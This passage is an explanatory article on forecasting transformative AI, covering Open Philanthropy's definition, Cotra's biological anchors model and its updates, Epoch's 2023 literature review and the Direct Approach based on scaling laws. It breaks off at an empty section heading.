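# Transformative AI as a Forecasting Target: Open Philanthropy's Timelines, Epoch's Models and the Questions Meant to Settle Them

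## 2016 to 2022: Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI and forecasts its date

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, coined the definition in 2016 to guide its spending on the risks of advanced AI. TAI is defined only by its effect on the world, whereas the better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers machines that match humans across most intellectual tasks, whatever their effect. Forecasters soon began estimating when TAI would arrive. They call such a forecast a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the year of arrival, and they often quote only the median, the year by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived.

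### The 2016 definition and the first forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He began by asking whether a cause could involve developments comparable to the most significant in history, a question a funder can ask about any cause. He thought most causes could not, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could.

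Karnofsky deliberately left human-like ability out of the definition. AI might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and still be useless at most of what people do. It might also greatly improve surveillance. A funder watching only for AGI could miss both cases. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that terms such as AGI imply that human-like or general systems deserve most of the concern. The broader definition also raises the odds of TAI arriving by a given date. Karnofsky wrote that his view of timing depended on there being many possible paths to TAI, some of which do not require copying most functions of the human brain.

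"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
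- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs doesn't require any impact. A system that could do most of the world's work would meet it as soon as it existed, even if nobody used it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one, and he based his predictions on the detailed one. The first TAI forecast therefore included a target defined by capability within one defined by impact.

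Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% probability of TAI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. He called the figure moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. One input was a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked leading researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which respondents gave it a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Since Karnofsky considered this a mostly stricter target than TAI, the survey also supported a probability of 10% or more for TAI. He gave the survey little weight because the respondents had answered off the cuff and may have been unusually enthusiastic about their own field. He gave more weight to long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei,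 Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders could not check this kind of reasoning, and Karnofsky conceded that he could not expect to be very convincing.

### How big a change, and what the date refers to

Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most newcomers to the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than anything else in the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. It was also far larger than the second and third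 industrial revolutions, so an AI boom that mattered as much as electrification would fall well short of TAI.

After clarifying the size of the impact, Muehlhauser made its timing less clear in a footnote. He explained that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect an impact of this size to have happened within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" the impact by then. He compared this to 1810, when most of the Industrial Revolution's effects still lay ahead but may have been all but guaranteed.

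A date for TAI could then mean the year a system exists, the year its consequences become unavoidable (lock-in), or the year people live through them, and these might be decades apart. Lock-in is the hardest to observe, because recognising it at the time requires predicting what follows. If TAI is dated by lock-in, a forecast of "TAI by 2036" could be correct even if the economy looked ordinary that year, and nobody would be able to confirm it for a generation.

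### Cotra's growth test

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the definition using gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly output adjusted for inflation. GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so the Industrial Revolution sped growth up about tenfold. By analogy, TAI is software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable to use. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so TAI must be able to raise that to 20–30%. The researcher Matthew Barnett quotes the key passage of the report in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

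An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth, 23 at 3%, 3.8 at 20% and 2.6 at 30%. This is why Cotra said that if someone develops TAI in a given year, the world economy would more than double within the next four years. She called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists consider even 6% growth implausible this century.

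The clause about profitable use separates the power of the software from the speed at which hospitals, factories and regulators take it up, which is sensible if the aim is to date a technology. It also makes the definition hypothetical. If laws kept the software out of half the economy and growth stayed at 3%, the software could still qualify, because growth *would* have reached 20% without those laws. Growth of 20% would be strong evidence that TAI had arrived, but slower growth would not rule it out. Forecasting questions later set thresholds for measured growth instead.

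### The biological anchors model

To turn this definition into a date, Cotra built a model known as biological anchors. It measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra set up six hypotheses about how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Their medians ranged from about 10²⁸, based on the learning of one human brain over a lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the hypotheses and left a 20% chance that 2020 methods would not work at any such scale. She then projected how much computation a developer could buy. Training becomes affordable in the first year when S × P × A is at least R, where S is the money available for the largest training run, P is the FLOP that a dollar buys, A is the gain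 from better algorithms since 2020 and R is the FLOP required. The product S × P × A is effective compute, or raw computation multiplied by algorithmic gains. The model forecasts when somebody could pay for the training run. It leaves out the time needed afterwards to build and deploy the system and for the economy to respond. Cotra's chart shows a 17% chance that training would be affordable by 2036, close to her forecast of about 15% for TAI itself by that year.

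### The updates

Karnofsky published new figures in 2021. In August 2022, Cotra restated her 2020 results in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* and replaced them with much earlier dates.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2036 | Median | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | – | at least 10% | – | – |
| Cotra, 2020 | – | about 15% | about 2050 | – |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | – | over 10% | about 2060 | about two thirds by 2100 |
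| Cotra, August 2022 | 15% | 35% | about 2040 | 60% by 2050 |

Cotra also expressed her change of mind as a ratio of odds. Raising her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% raised the odds from 0.18 to 0.54, a factor of about three. She took this to mean that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. That interpretation holds only if "TAI" means the same event in both forecasts, and her top-ranked reason for the change puts this in doubt.

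In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work in machine learning, which she called a lower bar. She argued that automated AI developers would quickly produce AI scientists. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, systems that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one. In her defence, she was still forecasting the same effect on the world and had changed her mind about how capable a system must be to cause it. Commenters replied that computing power limits frontier research more than human labour does, so automating the researchers would speed it up much less than she expected. If they are right, her new date is for a software engineering milestone, and the economic transition is as far off as it was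 before.

Two more of her reasons depend on this one. She had assumed that a transformative model must pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training for this would take a lot of compute because each practice task would run for hours before the model got any feedback. In 2022 she dropped the requirement because she had decided that a system for speeding up AI research could do without this ability, though she said she had seen little evidence that such training was becoming less compute-intensive. For the same reason, she gave more weight to scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. A language model gets feedback after about one second of subjective time, against an average of 32 seconds in her least compute-intensive neural-network hypothesis of 2020, which cuts training compute roughly thirtyfold if all else is equal.

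Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two years, but this moved her forecast only a little because she had already given it an 80% chance. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than professional forecasters expected, and she was unsure how much to make of it. She had also got the 2020 price of computing wrong by a combined factor of nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). With FLOP per dollar doubling every two and a half years, a factor of ten equals about eight years of hardware progress, but the forecast moves by less because spending grows and algorithms improve at the same time. Her last reason was a flaw in the model's structure and owed little to new data. She had projected spending and research progress as simple trends, although lucrative AI would attract investment and take over part of its own development.

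Some evidence pointed to a later date. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result implied that a model of a given size needs more training data than Cotra had assumed. One reader found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should delay anything. It pointed to a later date because Cotra had fixed the model's size by reference to the brain; someone who fixes the level of performance instead should move their date earlier. Cotra had also expected companies to commercialise language models more vigorously than they had. She judged these points much weaker than her reasons for an earlier date.

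Cotra did not say how many years each reason contributed, so nobody can divide the ten-year shift in her median exactly among them. But she ranked the lower bar and the two changes that depend on it highest, so not all of the move from 2050 to 2040 should be attributed to new evidence about AI.

The shape of the new distribution also drew criticism. It implies that the probability of TAI having arrived rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the decade after. Cotra answered that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for long, and that the yearly odds should fall if the boom ended without TAI. A commenter agreed that the growth would slow eventually, but replied that such a steep drop makes sense only for someone fairly sure the slowdown will come right around 2040, because uncertainty about its date would smooth the curve.

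### How the forecasts look from 2025 and 2026

Cotra has kept changing both her dates and the event she is forecasting. In comments written around the start of 2025, she said that her timelines had become much shorter and were close to those of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. She had funded tests made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI agents to master them in two to three years, but they were on course to do so in half that time. The differences she gave between her view and Greenblatt's imply a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, about five times what her 2020 model gave for those years. These probabilities, however, are for a level of capability well below TAI as she defined it in 2020. She also said that assistants that book flights and do the shopping, which she had expected to come first, had not appeared.

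By March 2026, Ajeya Cotra was giving a 10% chance, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year. By this she meant that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by no more than a quarter. She also forecasts "self-sufficient AI", systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it may never happen. Her forecast closest to the 2016 idea of transformative AI comes from a podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), where she said there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from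 that of hunter-gatherers. Cotra has also warned that once a timeline is down to a few years, the choice of definition can double or triple the median.

The 2020 model has since been partly tested. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices, and traces most of her error to one input. She had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but data from Epoch put the true figure at 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the amount at issue, takes 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. Better algorithms explain most of the gap. They improved efficiency threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3-fold. She based her estimate mainly on one paper about image classifiers, then deliberately lowered it. She had written that she spent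 less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

People have also disputed whether the late dates did harm. In December 2025 Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had looked to Open Philanthropy for grants, argued that the funder had let badly reasoned beliefs control its money. His main example was Cotra's 30-year median. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had held real power over funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Toby Ord produced figures from a 2017 exercise in which he and staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave their median dates for AGI. The median of the eight dates was 2034. These figures are a better answer to Yudkowsky's secondary charge, about effective altruists in Oxford,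 than to his charge about grants.

The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where a commenter familiar with the grantmaking made a more relevant point. The commenter wrote that many staff had thought worlds with short timelines were easier to influence, and that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. If so, the published median is a poor guide to the spending. This is an insider's impression, though, and a count of the grants would be better evidence. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and asked whether his dates had proved any more accurate than Cotra's. He answered that his message to her had been that neither of them knew, and that her premises were false.

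Both Yudkowsky and the Astral Codex Ten retrospective treat Cotra's 2050 as a date for AGI. Barnett objected to this by quoting her definition of TAI, which involves an economy that doubles in four years. That hasn't happened yet, and he still considers a median of about 2050 for it reasonable, though his own is about 2045. His defence supports the date but not the model behind it. The model forecast when a training run would become affordable, and its estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress was badly wrong under any definition of TAI.

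## January 2023: Epoch reviews the existing forecasts

By the end of 2022, there were many TAI forecasts besides Cotra's, but their methods differed so much that the results were hard to compare. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) compared ten of them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*. For each forecast, they listed the probability of "TAI/AGI" by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Where a forecaster had published only some of these numbers, they estimated the rest by fitting a curve. They also asked eight members of Epoch's staff how much they trusted each forecast, and turned the answers into weights.

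Half of the forecasts come from explicit models, which calculate dates from stated assumptions. The other half are people's judgements, based on whatever they knew, often including the models.

### How the models work

Wynroe and his co-authors divide the models into inside view and outside view. An inside-view model, such as Cotra's biological anchors model, starts from the way researchers build AI and extrapolates inputs like computing power and better algorithms. An outside-view model ignores these details and extrapolates from how long comparable achievements have taken or how often comparable changes have happened.

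The outside-view model that Epoch's staff trusted most was Open Philanthropy's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Each year without AGI counts as a failed trial. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown probability from past trials, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial after n failures. After 64 failed years, that is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

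Davidson rejects this result because the rule also implies a 50% chance that the field would succeed in its first year. He prefers the formula 1/(n + X), where 1/X is the chance of success on the first trial. He favours an X between 100 and 1,000, based on how other ambitious research programmes and transformative technologies have fared. An X of 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The probability rises if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, because he expects both to grow quickly. Davidson combines these versions, with an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

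Two more models take the outside view. The insights-based model starts with a guess at the share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes the rest will arrive at the steady rate seen since 1945. It counts only discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, an influential neural network design from the 1990s. The phase-transitions model builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on shifts to much faster economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. It uses the number of times the economy doubled between past shifts to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next one, and adds a separate estimate of the chance that AI will be involved.

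All three give a lot of probability to dates centuries away. In Davidson's formula, with an X of 300 and one trial a year, the probability of AGI reaches 50% about 360 years after 2020 but takes about 3,300 years to reach 90%, because every failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial. The phase-transitions model has a similar problem because there are so few earlier shifts to learn from. Epoch AI interprets these long tails as futures in which AI still needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Inside-view models mostly leave out such futures because they extrapolate inputs that people already understand.

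The remaining model takes the inside view of a different technology, brain emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates when it will be possible to scan a human brain and run it as software. This requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, an adequate scanner and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg ran 100,000 simulations with random values for each requirement, and counted emulation as arriving when the last requirement was met. The median date is 2064, but only "if it ever arrives". In 20% of the simulations, computers never become powerful enough. The review's table gives the 2064 median without this condition, along with an 88% probability by 2100. Including the failed runs would lower the 88% to about 70%, although Sandberg warns against taking the 20% too seriously.

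### The judgements and the table

Two of the judgements are the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. A third comes from a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers (17% of those invited). The fourth is the combined forecast of 314 users of the prediction site Metaculus in October 2022.

The fifth forecast, which Epoch's staff trusted most, comes from Samotsvety (2023), a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, though mostly on questions that resolve within a year. Eight members forecast when an AI would first be able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. The AI has to compete with someone from the top 5% in general knowledge who can consult experts. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants.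 The eight median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041.

The review lists 2043 for the group. Atkinson explained the difference in a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023). He had fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves, which moved the result slightly.

| Forecast | Event it dates | By 2050 | Median | Staff weight |
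|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| Biological anchors | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | AGI | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | AI-related shift to much faster economic growth | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based | Last discovery needed for AI | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Working emulation of a human brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
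| Models combined | | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgements** | | | | |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI able to pass an adversarial Turing test | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus users, 2022 | AGI, as defined in a Metaculus question | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | TAI | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Survey of researchers, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
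| Judgements combined | | 57% | 2045 | |

### Combining the forecasts

The combined medians for the two groups of forecasts are 44 years apart. Epoch doesn't merge them into one date, and it uses a different averaging method for each group.

For the judgements, Wynroe and his co-authors used a weighted geometric mean of odds, a standard way to pool the opinions of forecasters who have each considered all the evidence. Each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), each set of odds is raised to the power of its weight, and the results are multiplied. For 2050, in the order of the table, the sum runs:

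1.5^0.40 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.5^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34

Odds of 1.34 equal a probability of 57%, the published figure. An ordinary weighted average also gives 57%, because the judgements are fairly close together.

For the models, Epoch took an ordinary weighted average, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. The printed figures give 0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25, or about 29%, but the published figure is 27%. According to the appendix, Epoch averaged the fitted curves instead of the printed numbers, which probably explains the difference, since a fitted curve need not pass exactly through the points it is based on. The geometric mean of odds would have given about 24%.

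Epoch AI cautions that the combined result depends on the weights given to the models, and even more on the method of averaging. For 2050, however, the weights matter more. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Averaging the models with the first person's weights gives about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and with the second person's about 16%. Changing the averaging method only moves the result between 24% and 29%.

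Treating the weights as probabilities also assumes that only one of the models can be right. Brain emulation doesn't fit this assumption because it is one of several possible routes to TAI. If emulation had a 25% chance of arriving by 2050, and emulated brains were cheap enough to transform the economy, the chance of TAI by 2050 would be at least 25% whatever the other models implied. The mistake hardly affects the total because the emulation model's weight is only 0.03.

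Curve fitting distorted Karnofsky's forecast more. Epoch fitted a curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored his estimate of more than 10% by 2036. As a result, the table lists his forecast as 24% by 2030, a much bolder near-term forecast than any he had published. Epoch acknowledges that the curve probably misses important aspects of his beliefs.

### One label for several events

Wynroe and his co-authors say that their sources define AGI and TAI differently and so "forecast slightly different things", but the differences are more than slight. Only three of the ten forecast when TAI will arrive in roughly the 2016 sense: Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts, and the phase-transitions model, which is about a new era of growth. Biological anchors is also about TAI, but it estimates when somebody could afford to train it. The others forecast when AI will reach a certain level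 of ability, when a set of discoveries will be made, or when a brain will be emulated.

Among the judgement-based forecasts, those of human-level ability, from Samotsvety, Metaculus and the survey, have 71% of the weight. The combined median of 2045 is therefore mostly a date for machines that can match or outdo people, whether or not the economy has changed. Among the model-based forecasts, half of the weight is on a forecast of when training becomes affordable.

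This matters because many researchers doubt that economic transformation would reliably follow within a year or two of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a repeat of the 2022 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some of them estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once such machines existed. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. On those figures, a forecast date for such machines could be decades too early for TAI.

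Small changes of wording can also move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines *could* do the work better and more cheaply. Their combined median was 2116, compared with 2047 for machines that can do every task. That 69-year difference is larger than the gap between the review's models and judgements, even though an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Either way, differences between the review's forecasts can't be attributed to evidence about AI alone.

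Samotsvety's choice of event drew a similar objection. A commenter on the update pointed out that judges might still unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI might also pass the test and have little economic effect, because of regulation or high running costs. Misha Yagudin, one of the forecasters, replied that the team had been told to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore its edge cases. That instruction protects the forecast from technicalities, but it leaves outsiders unsure what each of the eight had in mind. The commenter partly accepted the reply but maintained that the shared idea of AGI behind it breaks down in important ways.

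Epoch uses one label for all ten forecasts, which makes it easy to read them as answers to the same question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which compares the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with other predictions, distinguishes between the events being forecast. It labels Cotra's 2020 dates as the point when the computing power required for TAI becomes attainable, and Samotsvety's as dates for AGI.

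### The review in 2026

Epoch AI hoped to revisit the review as new models and forecasts appeared. Four days after publication, the Samotsvety team met at Epoch's request to update its forecast, and Epoch soon replaced the team's numbers in the review. Otherwise the page still has its 2023 figures.

Both outside groups moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts' respondents brought their median for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, and their median for automating every occupation by 48 years. Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 in its previous forecast; in January 2023 its mean date for a 50% chance was 2041. The team attributed this partly to hands-on experience with new AI systems and partly to relying less on outside-view arguments such as Davidson's and more on thinking through AI progress year by year.

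80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, still relies on both 2023 forecasts in an overview that also cites Metaculus figures from February 2026. Its summary table wrongly gives Samotsvety's forecast the same definition as a Metaculus question that requires robotic skills. Samotsvety's forecast used the adversarial Turing test, which does not require them. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most of the forecasters it follows moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later, including Eli Lifland, who contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 forecast. All those who changed their dates again between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

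The review is thus out of date as a guide to what forecasters expect. Half of its combined model forecast also rests on biological anchors, whose estimate of algorithmic progress proved far too low. The review is still useful as a record of opinion around the launch of ChatGPT and for understanding the assumptions behind each model.

It also contains predictions that can be tested over time. The combined judgements gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025. That year passed without an economic transformation, but an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. For 2030 the judgements give 25% and the models 8%. If transformative AI arrives by then, the result will favour the judgements by about three to one. If it doesn't, the result will favour the models only slightly, by 92 to 75. Scoring the forecasts first requires deciding which of the events in the table counts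 as arrival.

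## 2023 to 2024: the Direct Approach estimates a date from scaling laws

A month after its review, Epoch published its own forecasting method. Cotra's biological anchors model had spread its estimate of the compute needed for TAI over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and it made no predictions about lesser systems that anyone could check in the meantime. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used measurements of language models instead of the comparison with brains. Their method became known as the Direct Approach because it works directly from scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's errors shrink as its training grows.

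### From imitation to competence

Suppose a judge cannot tell whether a language model or a human expert wrote a long text. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that the model is at least as competent as the expert at whatever the text required, because a less competent model would make mistakes that gave it away. For example, a program that failed to compile would expose a model imitating good programmers.

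The Direct Approach measures how closely a model matches an expert by its k-performance, the average amount of the model's output that a judge must see to tell it reliably from the expert's. One example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster. Nearly all chess games end before move 250, so the grandmaster could rarely identify the program from a single game, and it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

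However, a program can be competent without imitating people, as when it plays superb Go in a style no human would use. AI might therefore transform the world long before it could pass for human, and developers might find a method that takes less compute than imitation. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed because any amount that is enough for imitation should also be enough for competence.

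For TAI, Epoch chose the task of writing scientific papers, since it expects AI that can automate science to be transformative.

### From loss to compute

Developers train a language model to predict the next token and measure its loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss because text is partly unpredictable. The excess above that minimum measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It also equals the average evidence per token of human text, for an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities, that the model did not write it.

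The ideal judge starts with even odds and updates them after every token. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops once the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, and will be right nine times in ten. The average evidence needed is therefore 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need s times as many tokens, where s is the slowdown factor. This gives the k-performance:

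k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

L is the model's loss and E is the irreducible minimum. To connect the excess, L − E, to compute, they use a scaling law that DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. From its experiments, DeepMind estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

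Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For a total of C FLOP, the best split between model size and data gives an excess loss of roughly 1,070 / C^0.1535, where the exponent is αβ/(α + β). The required compute therefore rises with about the 6.5th power of k, so a model that has to fool the same judge for twice as long needs about 90 times as much compute.

### A worked example

Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens and the median estimate of the slowdown factor at 53. To fool a human judge for the length of one paper at 90% confidence, a model needs an excess loss of 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or about 0.017. Setting 1,070 / C^0.1535 equal to that gives a C of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If human judges are only 10 times slower than the ideal judge, rather than 53, the excess loss must fall to 0.003 and the compute requirement rises about 50,000-fold, to about 10³⁶ FLOP.

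Epoch's page lists A as 306, apparently a typo for 406. Using 306 would cut the requirement by slightly more than half, which matters little compared with the uncertainty about human judges.

Epoch's forecast takes ranges for both inputs from a poll of its staff. The slowdown factor has a 70% chance of lying between about 10 and 290. The necessary k-performance has an 80% chance of lying between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, the length of nearly four papers. Putting both medians into the formula gives about 10³⁵ FLOP.

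Epoch then lowers the probability of requirements close to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of the time, because that run had not produced TAI. Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch also shrinks every requirement's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to 5/7 of its original value. This turns 10³⁵ into about 10³². Epoch judges that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, so a factor of a thousand in the central estimate depends on a rough correction.

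### From compute to a date

In May 2023, Epoch released an interactive model that converts the requirement into a year. Like Cotra, it multiplies three quantities to project effective compute:

- **Spending:** the largest training run costs $61 million in 2023, and the figure grows each year until it nears a limit, probably between 0.014% and 1.5% of GWP.
- **Hardware:** a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, and more as chips become faster and more specialised.
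- **Algorithms:** efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, the rate measured in image recognition, multiplied by a staff estimate of how well that rate carries over to potentially transformative models. This also has a limit.

The model runs many simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. Epoch introduces the result as a forecast of when TAI "will be deployed", but the simulations don't model deployment. In them, TAI arrives once somebody could afford to train a model whose scientific papers pass for human work.

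The Direct Approach's forecast has moved several years earlier since the model's release. The 2023 figures come from Rose Hadshar, who analysed the model with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the May 2024 figures come from Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*.

| Version | Median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| May 2024 | 2033 | – | – | 79% |
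| Latest | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

Epoch's changelog accounts for only part of the shift. In July 2023, Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the image-recognition estimate and changed how it corrected for the upper bound. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. In October it raised its range for algorithmic progress. It also raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it had decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. Between the midpoints of those two ranges, the time spending takes to grow a hundredfold falls from more than nine years to just over four.

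In January 2024, Epoch also stopped presenting its distribution as if TAI were certain to arrive this century. The log has no later change to the inputs, so the move from 2033 to 2029 has no recorded cause. The technical appendix still lists the old growth rate for spending. Unlike Cotra's 2022 update, these revisions did not change the forecasting target. The documented revisions came from corrections and different readings of past trends.

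### Barnett's own forecast

Epoch warns that the model's output is not its authors' overall view. In Epoch's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (May 2023), Barnett gave a personal median of 2045, with an 18% chance of TAI before 2030 and 47% before 2043. He put the training requirement at around 10³² FLOP, so his later date doesn't come from rejecting the model's compute estimate.

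He was mostly allowing for factors outside the training run. He expected substantial delays from regulation, and noted that most of the world's labour is partly physical while general-purpose robots had made little progress. He also calculated that, even with software as efficient as the brain, all the AI chips then in existence could run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion. Factories would need years to make enough chips to close that gap, so he gave TAI only about a 1% chance of arriving within four years.

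Barnett also forecast a different event from the interactive model. He defined TAI by observable changes in the world, chiefly a jump in measured output, whereas the model estimates only when the necessary training run becomes affordable. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no regulation, wars or other major disruptions.

Like Cotra's 2020 model, the interactive model ignores the ways AI could speed up its own development, which is one reason to expect an earlier date. Barnett illustrated the effect with another of Davidson's models, which projected full automation around 2040 with these feedbacks and in 2053 without them.

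### What tournament forecasters made of it

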